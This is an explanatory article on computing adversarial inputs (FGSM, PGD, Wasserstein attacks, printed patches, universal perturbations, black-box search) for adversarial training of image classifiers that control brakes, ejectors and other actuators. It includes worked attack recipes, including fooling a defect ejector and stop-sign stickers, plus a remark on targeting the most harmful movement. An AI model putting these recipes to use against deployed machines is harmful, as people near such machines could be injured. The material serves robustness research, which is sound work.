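# Generating adversarial inputs to train image classifiers that control actuators

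## How an image classifier controls an actuator

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "pedestrian", "tree" or "cracked casting". An actuator is the part of a machine that acts on the world, such as a brake, motor, valve, gripper or ejector. In some machines, the label determines what the actuator does. For example, a car might brake because the network labelled something in the camera image as a pedestrian, or an air jet might blow a casting off a conveyor belt because the network labelled it as cracked.

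Someone with access to an image classifier can usually find a change to an image, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes the classifier return a wrong label. The altered image is called an adversarial input or, in much of the literature, an adversarial example. Engineers train the classifier on these images, each with its correct label, so that it makes fewer errors afterwards. How useful this training is depends partly on the machine the classifier is part of.

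### One signal through the loop

The German engineering company Robert Bosch has sought patents on several versions of this training, and the classifier sits in much the same control system in each. *Device And Method To Improve The Robustness Against 'adversarial Examples'* (Schmidt, Wong and Kolter, 2021), a US application by Bosch and Carnegie Mellon University, describes this system in full. At roughly even intervals, a sensor, preferably a camera, records the state of the actuator system, which is the inventors' term for the actuator and its environment. A receiving unit turns the sensor signal S into the input signal x, for instance by cutting out part of the picture. The classifier maps x to an output signal y, which holds one or more labels. A conversion unit translates y into a control signal A, which the actuator carries out.

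$$S \;\rightarrow\; x \;\rightarrow\; y \;\rightarrow\; A$$

Both units are optional, since the classifier can take the raw picture directly and its label can itself serve as the command. When a conversion unit is used, it deserves more attention than the inventors give it, because it determines whether a wrong label causes a wrong movement. If "pedestrian" and "cyclist" both lead to full braking, confusing them doesn't change the movement, but confusing "pedestrian" with "shadow" may kill someone.

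In a vehicle, the actuator is the brake, the engine, the drivetrain or the steering. The classifier detects nearby objects and classifies them, for example as pedestrians or trees, and the control signal depends on the class. In a factory, the actuator controls a punch cutter or a gun drill. A camera photographs a product, the classifier determines its state, and the machine adapts its next step on that product or its work on the following one. *Device and Method for Determining Adversarial Perturbations of a Machine Learning System* (2023) describes a classifier that decides whether a product on a conveyor has a defect and an actuator that removes defective products. *Method and system for an adversarial training using meta-learned initialization* (2023) describes a power driver that stops turning once the camera shows the fastener flush with the surface.

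Some systems control the actuator differently when an image is doubtful. *Method and Device for Improving the Robustness Against "Adversarial Examples"* (Mummadi, Metzen and Fischer, 2021) adds a second network that estimates the probability that somebody has manipulated the image. When the estimate reaches a threshold, the actuator goes into a safe mode, for example one that keeps the control signal below a critical value. Schmidt and colleagues use only the classifier. While the machine runs, their system computes an adversarial input from the current image, compares the labels of the two images, and slows the actuator's movements if the labels differ.

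### Scores, loss and two gradients

Before it returns a label, the classifier computes a list of class scores f(x), one number per class, and a selector then picks the class with the highest score. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

If the scores are 2 for "pedestrian", 1 for "tree" and 0 for "empty road", the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, and the label is "pedestrian".

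Training needs a measure of how wrong the classifier is. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class y:

$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\ln p_y$$

Here θ stands for the weights, the network's adjustable numbers. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the object is a pedestrian and 1.41 if it is a tree. The loss is 4.4 when the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.012, and zero when it gives that class a probability of 1.

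The loss depends on the weights and on the image, and Lamarr Institute's *What are adversarial examples?* derives both training and attack from that fact. A gradient is a list of slopes: for each number that someone might change, it gives the rate at which the loss rises. The gradient with respect to the weights, written ∇<sub>θ</sub>L, has one entry per weight, and training repeatedly moves the weights a small step against it, so that the loss falls. For the gradient with respect to the input, ∇<sub>x</sub>L, the weights stay fixed and the pixels vary. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries in that gradient, one for each pixel in each colour channel. For a small change δ to the picture,

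$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; L(\theta, x, y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

so a change that follows the gradient makes the classifier more wrong. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one such step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones.

Standard training uses only the weight gradient, on unaltered images. Adversarial training first uses the input gradient to alter an image so that the loss rises, then uses the weight gradient to reduce the loss on the altered image. The old alterations may no longer work after the weights change, so the training program computes new ones.

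### Adversarial inputs, budgets and two kinds of accuracy

The change δ is called a perturbation. An altered image x + δ is an adversarial input if the classifier mislabels it even though the correct label has not changed. Every definition needs a limit on δ to keep the correct label the same. According to the lecture slides of the KAIST Algorithmic Intelligence Lab (2022), a large enough change will also fool a human observer, so the classifier's answer no longer counts as a mistake.

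Schmidt and colleagues use a slightly different test. They treat the class that the classifier assigns to the original picture as correct, and look for an altered picture that it classifies differently. This suits a machine in operation, where nobody is available to supply correct labels. An odd consequence is that a perturbation that corrects a misclassification also counts as adversarial.

The perturbation set contains all the changes that a training run or a test allows. The most common form limits the change to each pixel separately by a budget ε. An 8-bit colour channel stores brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8 lets a pixel with the value 120 take any value from 112 to 128, and a pixel with the value 3 take any value from 0 to 11. Many papers rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1, which makes the same budget 8/255, or about 0.031.

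A per-pixel limit is a rather poor fit for a machine that moves. Schmidt and colleagues observe that shifting a dark object by one pixel in front of a bright background barely changes the physical scene but greatly changes some pixel values. If the object has brightness 20 and the background 230, pixels at the object's edge change by 210 steps, about 26 times a budget of 8. A classifier that withstands every change within that budget is therefore not guaranteed to classify a part correctly when it lies one pixel further along the belt. Schmidt and colleagues replace the per-pixel limit with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness has to move and how far. Other work allows a patch, a visible printed pattern that may take any colours but covers only part of the scene. Any perturbation set is an assumption about what will happen in front of the camera, and someone has to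 justify it for the particular machine.

With a perturbation set in hand, two figures describe a classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after a stated attack, within a stated budget, has altered them:

$$\text{clean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat y(x_i) = y_i] \qquad \text{robust} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat y(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } \hat y(x_i+\delta_i) = y_i]$$

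Here ŷ is the label the classifier returns, n is the number of test images, and δ<sub>i</sub> is the perturbation the attack found for image i. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy and can be far lower. According to Microsoft Research, adversarial examples turn up everywhere, even in networks that do well on new, unaltered images.

Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack as much as on the perturbation budget. A weak attack misses perturbations that a better one would find, so the measured accuracy is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Testers therefore want an adaptive attack, which is optimised against the defended classifier itself. A certified result is stronger because it rests on a proof that covers every input in the perturbation set, whether or not any attack would have found it.

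### When an error moves a machine

A benchmark tests a classifier on a fixed set of images. The classifier's answers don't affect which image comes next, and every error counts equally. Lamarr Institute's *Priority for safe Machine Learning* mentions a success rate of 90% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and also warns that hostile attacks in traffic could seriously harm people. Estimating the risk of such harm from a benchmark success rate takes several steps.

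The sensor in the Bosch scheme observes the actuator and its surroundings, so each action changes what the camera records next. Engineers call this a closed loop. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h may have a camera that records 30 pictures a second. If the classifier misses a pedestrian in one picture, the car does not brake, and the pedestrian is 46 centimetres closer in the next picture. The shorter distance may well help, because a larger figure is easier to recognise and half a metre is seldom decisive.

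The danger then depends on whether the classifier's errors are independent. If a classifier misses one image in ten and the misses are independent, the chance of ten misses in a row is one in ten billion. But a sticker on a road sign stays in view from one image to the next, so the misses it causes are strongly correlated. Two classifiers with the same accuracy per image can therefore pose very different dangers when they control a brake. An error can also move the machine somewhere it would not otherwise have gone, such as too close to a kerb, where the images are unlike any in the training data.

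The feedback loop is looser on the conveyor belt. Each casting passes the camera once, and the ejector's action has little effect on the next picture, which shows a different casting. Errors therefore do not build on one another, but there is also no second picture of the same casting to correct them. The loop is closed when the machine adapts its work on each product to the state of the previous one. A wrong label on a sound part can then lead the machine to spoil the next part.

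### Two aims that often get mixed up

Some people train classifiers on adversarial inputs to resist attackers. Others want fewer mistakes on ordinary pictures taken in fog, in low sun or through a dirty lens. Brunner (2024), in *Improving resilience and robustness in artificial intelligence systems*, addresses the risk of attack and asks for sufficient proof of robustness before anyone uses a system in a high-risk application. Berens (2025), in a dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, pursues the second aim, adding disturbances to the training of object detectors because sensors in real use cannot avoid them.

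The difference shows in what the training tries to make small:

$$\text{attacker:}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] \qquad \text{ordinary use:}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big]$$

An attacker looks for the worst perturbation in the set 𝒮. Fog and dirt follow some distribution 𝒩 that does not depend on the classifier's gradient, so the relevant measure for them is the classifier's average performance over 𝒩. Good worst-case performance over 𝒮 is weak evidence of good average performance over 𝒩, and the reverse is also true.

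The aim of adversarial training depends largely on who can alter what the camera sees. Anyone can put a printed pattern beside a road, but an attacker would have to be inside the plant to put one in a closed inspection cabinet, and could probably find easier ways to do damage there. For many production lines, the only realistic reason for adversarial training is therefore to reduce ordinary mistakes, and robust accuracy is at best a proxy for that.

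The patent literature blurs the distinction between handling everyday disturbances and resisting attacks. *Meta-learned initialization*, the 2023 patent on adversarial training, describes training meant to help a classifier recognise a vehicle "in non-optimal conditions or during adversarial attacks". Schmidt and colleagues claim a classifier with "improved accuracy" but do not specify on which images. They consider shifts, rotations and motion blur, which are everyday disturbances, but their method searches for the most harmful of these, as an attacker would.

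### What the patents are evidence of

Schmidt and colleagues list uses ranging from cars and gun drills to washing machines, door locks and MRI scanners, nearly always with the verb "may". Their patent document is good evidence that they had described the method by a certain date and wanted to cover these uses, but poor evidence that anyone built the machines.

Much of this description is stock text. Cohen, Schmidt and Kolter (2021), in an application also called *Device And Method To Improve The Robustness Against 'adversarial Examples'*, claim a different method, in which the classifier labels many noisy copies of a picture and the most common label is chosen. Yet they repeat the passage on the control loop almost word for word, and one paragraph refers to a step 916, which belongs to a flow chart in the application by Schmidt and colleagues. The five documents that describe this loop are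 therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to five independent ones.

A granted patent does not show that the method works, because examiners apply legal tests. The European Patent Office granted Schmidt and colleagues a patent in July 2024, according to its record of *Device and Method to Improve the Robustness Against 'Adversarial Examples'* (2020), and the US office granted one to Cohen and colleagues (2025) in March 2025. *Device and Method for Training a Classifier*, from Prosecution Insights, reproduces a case in which a US examiner rejected all twelve claims of another Bosch application on adversarial training, partly because a person could in principle pick and adapt the perturbations mentally.

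Not all inventors in this field favor training on adversarial images. *Method, Apparatus and Computer Program for generating robust automated learning systems* objects that such retraining is slow and costly and very likely leaves some harmful perturbations uncovered. It promotes an alternative based on proof, so it is not a neutral source, but the objection is fair.

The Bosch inventors report no measurements of their methods, such as clean accuracy, robust accuracy or the number of wrong movements. Schmidt and colleagues cite a Microsoft patent by Criminisi, Nori and colleagues (2018) that does include measurements. In the application for it, *Neural Network Image Classifier* (2017), two rounds of training on images from a gradient search raised a network's accuracy on such images from 28.0% to 63.1%, but it reached only 3.5% on adversarial images that the inventors had found by another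 method. The application's results table omits accuracy on unaltered images, and the network did not control a machine.

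## Computing adversarial inputs

In the Microsoft application, the inventors computed two sets of adversarial images in different ways, and the network did far worse on one set than on the other. Computing such images requires choosing which changes to allow and how to search among them. A classifier trained on the results learns to withstand little beyond the changes that the search finds.

### Which changes leave the label true

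*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian et al., 2021) defines the allowed versions of a picture as all the images that people would accept as having the same label. That is the right definition, but a program can't evaluate it, so programs use a substitute, usually a limit ε on how much each pixel may change. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov et al., 2017) also uses this limit and calls fuller notions of visual similarity an important direction for future research.

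A sensible budget is at least the smallest brightness difference the image can record. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that an 8-bit image discards differences below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to them. The budget should also be no more than half the range, because, as Mądry and colleagues note, a larger one lets an attacker turn any picture into a uniform grey that nobody could label. A common choice for photographs is 8/255, which Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) describe in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* as barely noticeable to people.

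A change that people barely notice can still remove the feature a classifier is meant to detect. Suppose a hairline crack has brightness 100 and the metal around it 112. A budget of 8 is enough to erase the crack by raising its pixels by 6 and lowering the metal's by 6. The image then shows a sound casting but is still labelled "cracked", and a classifier trained on it learns to eject sound castings. For this inspection task, the budget has to stay below 6, half the contrast of the faintest defect that matters. By contrast, Goodfellow and colleagues could justify a budget of 0.25 of the full range for handwritten digits, because each pixel is essentially either ink or paper and people can still read the altered digit.

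Sensor noise is easy to measure by photographing the same part a hundred times, with nothing moving, and calculating the spread of each pixel. If the standard deviation is 2 brightness steps and the noise is roughly Gaussian, a reading differs from its mean by more than 8 steps about once in 16,000 readings. A picture with 150,528 entries then has about nine or ten such readings, so ordinary noise slightly exceeds a budget of 8. Yet the classifier handles this noise well and fails on adversarial perturbations that stay within the budget. Measuring noise helps to set the size of the budget, but the classifier's errors come mostly from the direction of the change.

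### One step: the fast gradient sign method

For a small change δ, the loss rises by about δ · ∇<sub>x</sub>L. Written out for the individual pixels, with g<sub>i</sub> for the slope of the loss at pixel i, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\delta}\; \sum_i \delta_i\, g_i \qquad \text{subject to } |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i$$

Each term contains only one pixel's change, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. Where the slope is positive, the best change is +ε, and where it is negative, −ε. Together these changes are the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues:

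$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big), \qquad \text{rise in loss} \approx \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

Only the sign of each slope matters, so a pixel with a tiny slope changes as much as one with a large slope. The program then clips any pixel whose brightness has left the valid range.

FGSM uses one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute all 150,528 slopes. It does not guarantee that the label will change, but a second forward pass can check whether it has. Lechner and colleagues report that adversarial training often uses FGSM because it is fast.

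This single step causes many errors in networks that had only standard training. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9% with a budget of 0.25. A stronger network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers, so a machine that stops only when its classifier is unsure would seldom have stopped.

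### An ejector that misses a defective part

Take a classifier with only four inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1. It computes a score z = w·x + b, and a positive score means "defective" and fires the ejector. The weights are w = (2, −3, 1, −1), the offset is b = 0.35, and a defective part gives the readings x = (0.60, 0.40, 0.30, 0.50). The score is

$$z = 1.20 - 1.20 + 0.30 - 0.50 + 0.35 = 0.15$$

so the ejector fires, as it should. The usual loss for a defective part is ln(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), which rises as the score falls. FGSM therefore lowers each reading with a positive weight and raises each reading with a negative one. With ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, the readings change as follows:

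| Input | Weight | Reading before | Reading after | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.600 | 0.569 | 1.200 | 1.137 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.400 | 0.431 | −1.200 | −1.294 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.269 | 0.300 | 0.269 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.500 | 0.531 | −0.500 | −0.531 |

The change to each reading lowers the score by ε times the absolute value of its weight. These absolute values add up to 7, so with ε = 8/255 the score falls by 7 × 8/255, or about 0.22, to −0.07, and the defective part passes.

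For a linear score like this one, the approximation behind FGSM is exact, and no other change within the budget lowers the score further. The smallest budget that works is therefore 0.15/7, or about 5.5 brightness steps, so the ejector still fires with a budget of 5. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a related formula that moves every input by twice this amount, which turns the score into its negative, here −0.15. In both calculations, a small change to each input is enough when the score is small compared with the sum of the weights' absolute values.

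That sum tends to be large for pictures. Give the classifier 150,528 inputs, each with a weight of size 0.01. FGSM now shifts the score by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \tfrac{8}{255} \times 150{,}528 \times 0.01 \approx 47$$

Now change every input by the same amount but choose each sign by tossing a coin. About half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. What remains has a standard deviation of

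$$\varepsilon \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.12$$

When changes to n inputs all push the score the same way, their total effect grows in proportion to n, while the effect of random changes grows only with the square root of n. In the large example, the ratio between the two is √150,528, or about 388. A score of 1 there is more than eight standard deviations from zero for random signs, so they would almost never flip it, whereas FGSM could flip a score of 40. In the four-input example, FGSM shifts the score by about 0.22, while the shift from random signs has a standard deviation of about 0.12, and 3 of the 16 possible sign patterns let the part through.

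Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like this linear score. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they follow a different linear formula in each region of the input space, and the researchers computed exactly where a straight line from an image crosses from one region to another. They found many crossings even within small perturbations, and more along the FGSM direction than along random ones. They took this as refuting the linear explanation, which may be too strong a conclusion, because the number of crossings doesn't measure how much the slope changes at each one. If a line crosses a hundred regions with nearly equal slopes, the score along it is still almost linear. But the slopes at the original image can evidently become outdated along the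 way, which is a good reason to recompute them.

### Many steps: iterated FGSM and PGD

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced an iterated FGSM, which takes several small steps instead of one. The method starts from the original image. Each step computes the slopes at the current image, changes every pixel by one brightness level in the direction of its slope's sign, and clips the result to stay within the budget ε of the original. The number of steps is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, so a budget of 8 takes 10 steps and a budget of 16 takes 20, which is enough for a pixel to reach the limit with a few steps to spare.

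Projected gradient descent, as Mądry and colleagues use it, adds a random start:

1. Add to every pixel of x a random number between −ε and ε. The result is the starting image x<sup>0</sup>.
2. Run a forward and a backward pass at the current image x<sup>t</sup> to get the gradient of the loss.
3. Move every pixel by the step size α in the direction of its slope's sign.
4. Project the result back into the perturbation set. For a per-pixel budget, this means pulling every pixel that has strayed too far back to the nearest allowed value, and keeping it within the valid range of brightness.
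5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the chosen number of steps. If computing time allows, begin again from other random starts and keep the image with the highest loss.

In one line, with Π for the projection:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

If a pixel has brightness 120, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2, the random start might put the pixel at 125. If its slope is positive, the first step takes it to 127 and the second to 129, which the projection reduces to 128. It stays there until changes to other pixels make its slope negative.

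The step size and the number of steps together determine how far a pixel's value can move. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of 8 brightness levels and seven steps of 2. This allows 14 levels of movement, so a pixel that starts at one edge of the 16-level range can't quite reach the other. Their strongest test used 20 steps, which is enough to cross the range. For MNIST, they used a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01.

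The extra computation does find more errors. Against one of their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, FGSM left an accuracy of 56.1%, PGD with 7 steps 50.0%, and PGD with 20 steps 45.8%. The cost rises in proportion to the number of steps and starts:

| Attack on one image | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 |
| Iterated FGSM, budget 8, as in Kurakin and colleagues | 10 | 10 |
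| PGD in CIFAR-10 training, as in Mądry and colleagues | 7 | 7 |
| PGD in MNIST training, as in Mądry and colleagues | 40 | 40 |
| PGD in an MNIST test, 100 steps from each of 20 starts | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Lechner and colleagues say PGD takes too much computation for training and use iterated FGSM for their driving networks. But each step takes practically the same amount of computation in both methods, and PGD takes more only when it uses more steps or more starts.

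The number of starts needed has to be found by experiment. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses were similar, with no outliers, although the perturbations were far apart. They conjecture from this that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. Their evidence comes from images of digits and photographs 32 pixels wide, so it is weaker for classifiers that process large camera images of a factory floor or a street.

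The attack described so far accepts any wrong label, but it can also aim for a particular one by lowering the loss for that label. Kurakin and colleagues target the class that the network considers least likely, to avoid uninteresting errors such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. Schmidt and colleagues increase the difference between the target class's score and the original class's score. When the classifier controls actuators, the best target is usually the label that triggers the most harmful movement, because a search for any wrong label may use its steps to produce an error that doesn't change the movement, such as labeling a pedestrian "cyclist".

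### Measuring the change by other distances

PGD works with any perturbation set for which a program can do two things: find the most harmful step of a given size and return to the nearest allowed image. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, write the method in this general form:

$$x^{t+1} = \text{proj}_{\mathcal{B}(x,\varepsilon)}\Big(x^t + \arg\max_{\|v\|\le\alpha} v^{T}\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\Big)$$

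Here 𝓑(x, ε) is the set of images within distance ε of the original. Measuring distance by the largest change to any pixel gives the familiar sign step. With Euclidean distance, the step is proportional to the gradient, so inputs with steeper slopes change more. In the ejector example, the second reading would change three times as much as the third. Limiting the number of altered inputs leads to attacks such as the saliency-map method, which researchers have also tried on plant sensors.

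The Wasserstein distance in the application by Schmidt and colleagues comes from the same work as the paper by Wong and colleagues. After scaling each image so that its brightness adds up to 1, the distance is the cost of the cheapest way to turn one image into the other by moving brightness between pixels:

$$d_W(x, x') = \min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\, C_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i, \quad \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = x'_j$$

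Π<sub>ij</sub> is the amount of brightness moved from pixel i to pixel j, and C<sub>ij</sub> is the distance between them. Moving a tenth of the brightness by one pixel adds 0.1 to the sum of Π<sub>ij</sub>C<sub>ij</sub>.

Shifting an image by one pixel is a small change in Wasserstein distance but a large per-pixel change. Wong and colleagues show the reverse with a six-pixel image. Making it slightly greyer changes each pixel only a little but produces a large Wasserstein distance, because brightness has to move halfway across the image. So neither measure's set of allowed changes contains the other's. Since the total brightness is fixed, the Wasserstein distance can't represent a lamp getting brighter.

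Suppose a 100 by 100 pixel image shows a bright casting on a dark belt. The casting is a 30 by 30 pixel square with brightness 230, and the belt has brightness 20. Moving the casting one pixel along the belt gives a Wasserstein distance of about 0.49 from the original image, and moving it two pixels gives about 0.97. The largest per-pixel change is 210 in both cases. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reports that for common real-world changes, the Wasserstein distance, unlike the Euclidean distance, grows roughly in proportion to the size of the change.

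Schmidt and colleagues describe a search that starts with the original image and a target class, such as the one with the second-highest score. Each round moves the image along the gradient of the score difference, with an initial step size of 20, and then projects it onto the set of images within the allowed Wasserstein distance. The step size grows by a factor of 1.1 every 20 rounds. The search ends when the target class scores higher than the original class or the search reaches its round limit. The printed flow chart has two errors that an engineer would need to correct. After each round, it returns to the projection step instead of the gradient step, so the image would stop changing. It also resets its round counter to zero every 20 rounds, so a limit of 20 rounds or more would never take effect.

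The projection is the hard part with the Wasserstein distance, because the program has to find the best transport plan, which has 2.5 billion entries for one colour channel of 224 by 224 pixels. A per-pixel budget needs only one comparison per pixel. The inventors add an entropy term, which favours spread-out plans and lets the program approximate the solution quickly with the Sinkhorn iteration. Wong and colleagues also let brightness move only to nearby pixels, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

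With a radius of 0.1, their attack cut the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 network from 94.7% to 3%. A network with certified training against per-pixel changes fell only from 66% to 61%, so some of its robustness carried over. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) measured the exact distances and found that the approximate projection left images well inside the allowed radius, which makes the attack substantially weaker than it could be. High accuracies under this attack therefore overstate robustness, though this hardly matters for a network already down to 3%. A radius of 0.1 is also small for the casting above, where it covers about a fifth of a one-pixel shift.

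### Perturbations that have to work in front of a camera

All these methods edit the digital picture. An attacker beside a road can only change objects, and the image that reaches the classifier depends on the printer, the light, the distance and the camera. Kurakin and colleagues tested how well altered images still fool a classifier after being printed on an office printer and photographed with a phone. Under FGSM with a budget of 16, a network labelled 36.3% of the digital images and 36.4% of the photographs correctly. The iterated attack towards the least likely class cut accuracy to 1.0% on the digital images but only to 60.0% on the photographs. Its repeated steps exploit fine details that printing and photographing tend to destroy.

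These percentages come from about a hundred images per setting and probably don't carry over to other equipment. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports that printing destroyed plain FGSM and PGD perturbations at budgets from 2 to 16, so the network classified the images correctly. The researchers restored the attacks by including the printer and camera in the search. They computed the loss from the network's output on the printed and photographed image, then passed the gradient back as though printing and photographing had not changed the pixels. The network's accuracy on the printed images then fell to zero in many cases.

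A moving camera needs a more general method, because it sees the object from many positions. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced one called expectation over transformation. They choose a distribution T of views, such as rotations, distances and lighting, and look for one altered object x′ that works on average over all of them:

$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y_{target}\,|\,t(x')\big) - \lambda\, d\big(t(x'),\, t(x)\big)\Big]$$

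The second term keeps the altered object similar in appearance to the original. At every step, the program draws a batch of random views, computes the gradient for each and follows the average gradient. For solid objects, the batch had 40 views, so each step required 40 forward and 40 backward passes.

Athalye and colleagues applied this method to the surface colours of a 3D-printed turtle, and also simulated camera noise and the printer's colour errors. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82, gave another wrong label in 16 and was right in 2. It labelled a baseball "espresso", as intended, in 59 of 100 photographs. They also observe that a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation, which is easier to see.

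Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on hiding the change. They replace part of the picture with a patch p and let it take any colours:

$$\hat p = \arg\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\Big[\log P\big(y_{target}\,|\,A(p, x, l, t)\big)\Big]$$

The operator A rotates and scales the patch according to t and pastes it into image x at location l. Because the search averages over many images, the patch doesn't depend on a particular scene. In one demonstration, a network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the researchers put the printed patch beside the banana, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. The patch had to fill more of the picture to fool an app whose classifier they had not used in the search. Attacks on camera-guided robot arms also use patches of this kind.

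The range of views in the search should match the views the machine will encounter. *Vision Transformers* (2025) gives one set of values: rotations up to 20 degrees either way, sizes from 25% to 125%, shear, small changes in brightness and contrast, and random noise. An object's apparent size is inversely proportional to its distance, so these sizes cover a fivefold range of distances. That range may be too narrow for a car approaching a sign, but it's far too wide for a fixed camera above a conveyor belt, where the search would waste computation on views that never occur.

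*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known attack on a road sign, which aims to make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign. The search averages over artificial changes and, because simulated views may miss physical effects, over photographs of real signs at different distances and angles. A mask confines the perturbation to chosen areas of the sign, and an extra term penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. To place the mask, Eykholt and colleagues first ran the search over the whole sign with a penalty that favours altering few pixels. They then computed the final stickers for the areas where the changes were concentrated.

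The attack, which used black and white stickers on a real stop sign, succeeded in all 15 combinations of distance and angle in the laboratory. The researchers then drove towards the sign with a phone camera on the car and ran the network on every tenth frame. It classified the sign as "speed limit 45" in 84.8% of these frames. A majority vote over successive frames, which the researchers expect a self-driving car to use, would not have corrected the error.

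The experiment was an important demonstration, but it didn't measure the risk to a car controlled by a classifier. The researchers built their own classifier, which distinguished only 17 kinds of sign and was 91% accurate on its test set. They cropped the sign out of each frame by hand, and with less careful cropping, the classifier read an average of about 70% of frames as a speed limit. The car drove at no more than 20 mph, and the classifier wasn't connected to the brakes.

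Distance also matters, because a car that slows gently from 50 km/h needs to start braking roughly 30 metres before the sign. The furthest laboratory view was from 12 metres. The recordings from the moving car began at about 76 metres, but the researchers give a single success rate for the whole approach, even though a failure at 40 metres would affect the braking far more than one at 5.

### One perturbation for many images

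In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found faint patterns that work on most images, as a patch does in many scenes, but cover the whole picture. Their algorithm starts with a pattern v of all zeros and goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever v doesn't change the current image's label, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that would move the image, with v added, into another class. It adds this change to v and projects the sum back into the budget. It repeats the passes through the images until v changes the labels of a chosen share of them.

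Patterns computed from 10,000 images with a budget of 10 out of 255 changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of new images, depending on the network. These figures include images that the network had already misclassified. A pattern computed from only 500 images changed the labels of more than 30% of new ones. Patterns also partly transferred to other networks. One computed for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of labels on each of the five others tested.

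For a fixed camera, a universal pattern resembles something that could physically happen, such as a film or smear on the lens that adds roughly the same change to every image. It also takes little computation, because the search runs once and the pattern is then added to each new image.

Mummadi and colleagues compute universal patterns for networks that guide an actuator by assigning a class to every pixel. They follow the gradient over a whole training set. To simulate an attacker who wants a class to disappear, they take the network's output and give every pixel of that class the label of the nearest pixel of another class. They then search for a pattern that makes the network produce this altered output. Because the target comes from the network's output, no one has to label the images by hand.

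They also suggest building the pattern from a small tile that repeats across the image. A pattern for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 adjustable numbers, while a tile of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072. Adjusting fewer numbers makes the search less likely to find a pattern that works only on the training pictures.

### Searching without a gradient

Some classifiers offer no usable gradient. The supplier may provide only the outputs, or the program may count and threshold sensor readings before it passes them to the network. Gradient methods can still work with integer inputs if the network itself is differentiable, because a sign step of exactly 1 keeps the inputs integers. Kurakin and colleagues used such steps on pixel values.

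*Device and Method for Determining Adversarial Perturbations of a Machine Learning System*, the Bosch application from 2023, describes a random search for such cases. One of its examples is a classifier that receives features such as the pulse length of a radar signal and estimates the distance or speed of an object. The search needs only the classifier's outputs:

1. Draw a random perturbation, with whole numbers wherever the input consists of whole numbers.
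2. Add it to the input signal.
3. Run the classifier on the result.
4. Compute the loss between the classifier's output and the desired output, preferably with the loss function from its training.
5. If the loss is higher than the best so far, save the perturbation as the new best.
6. Draw the next perturbation, optionally from a distribution centred on the best one, and repeat for a set number of rounds.

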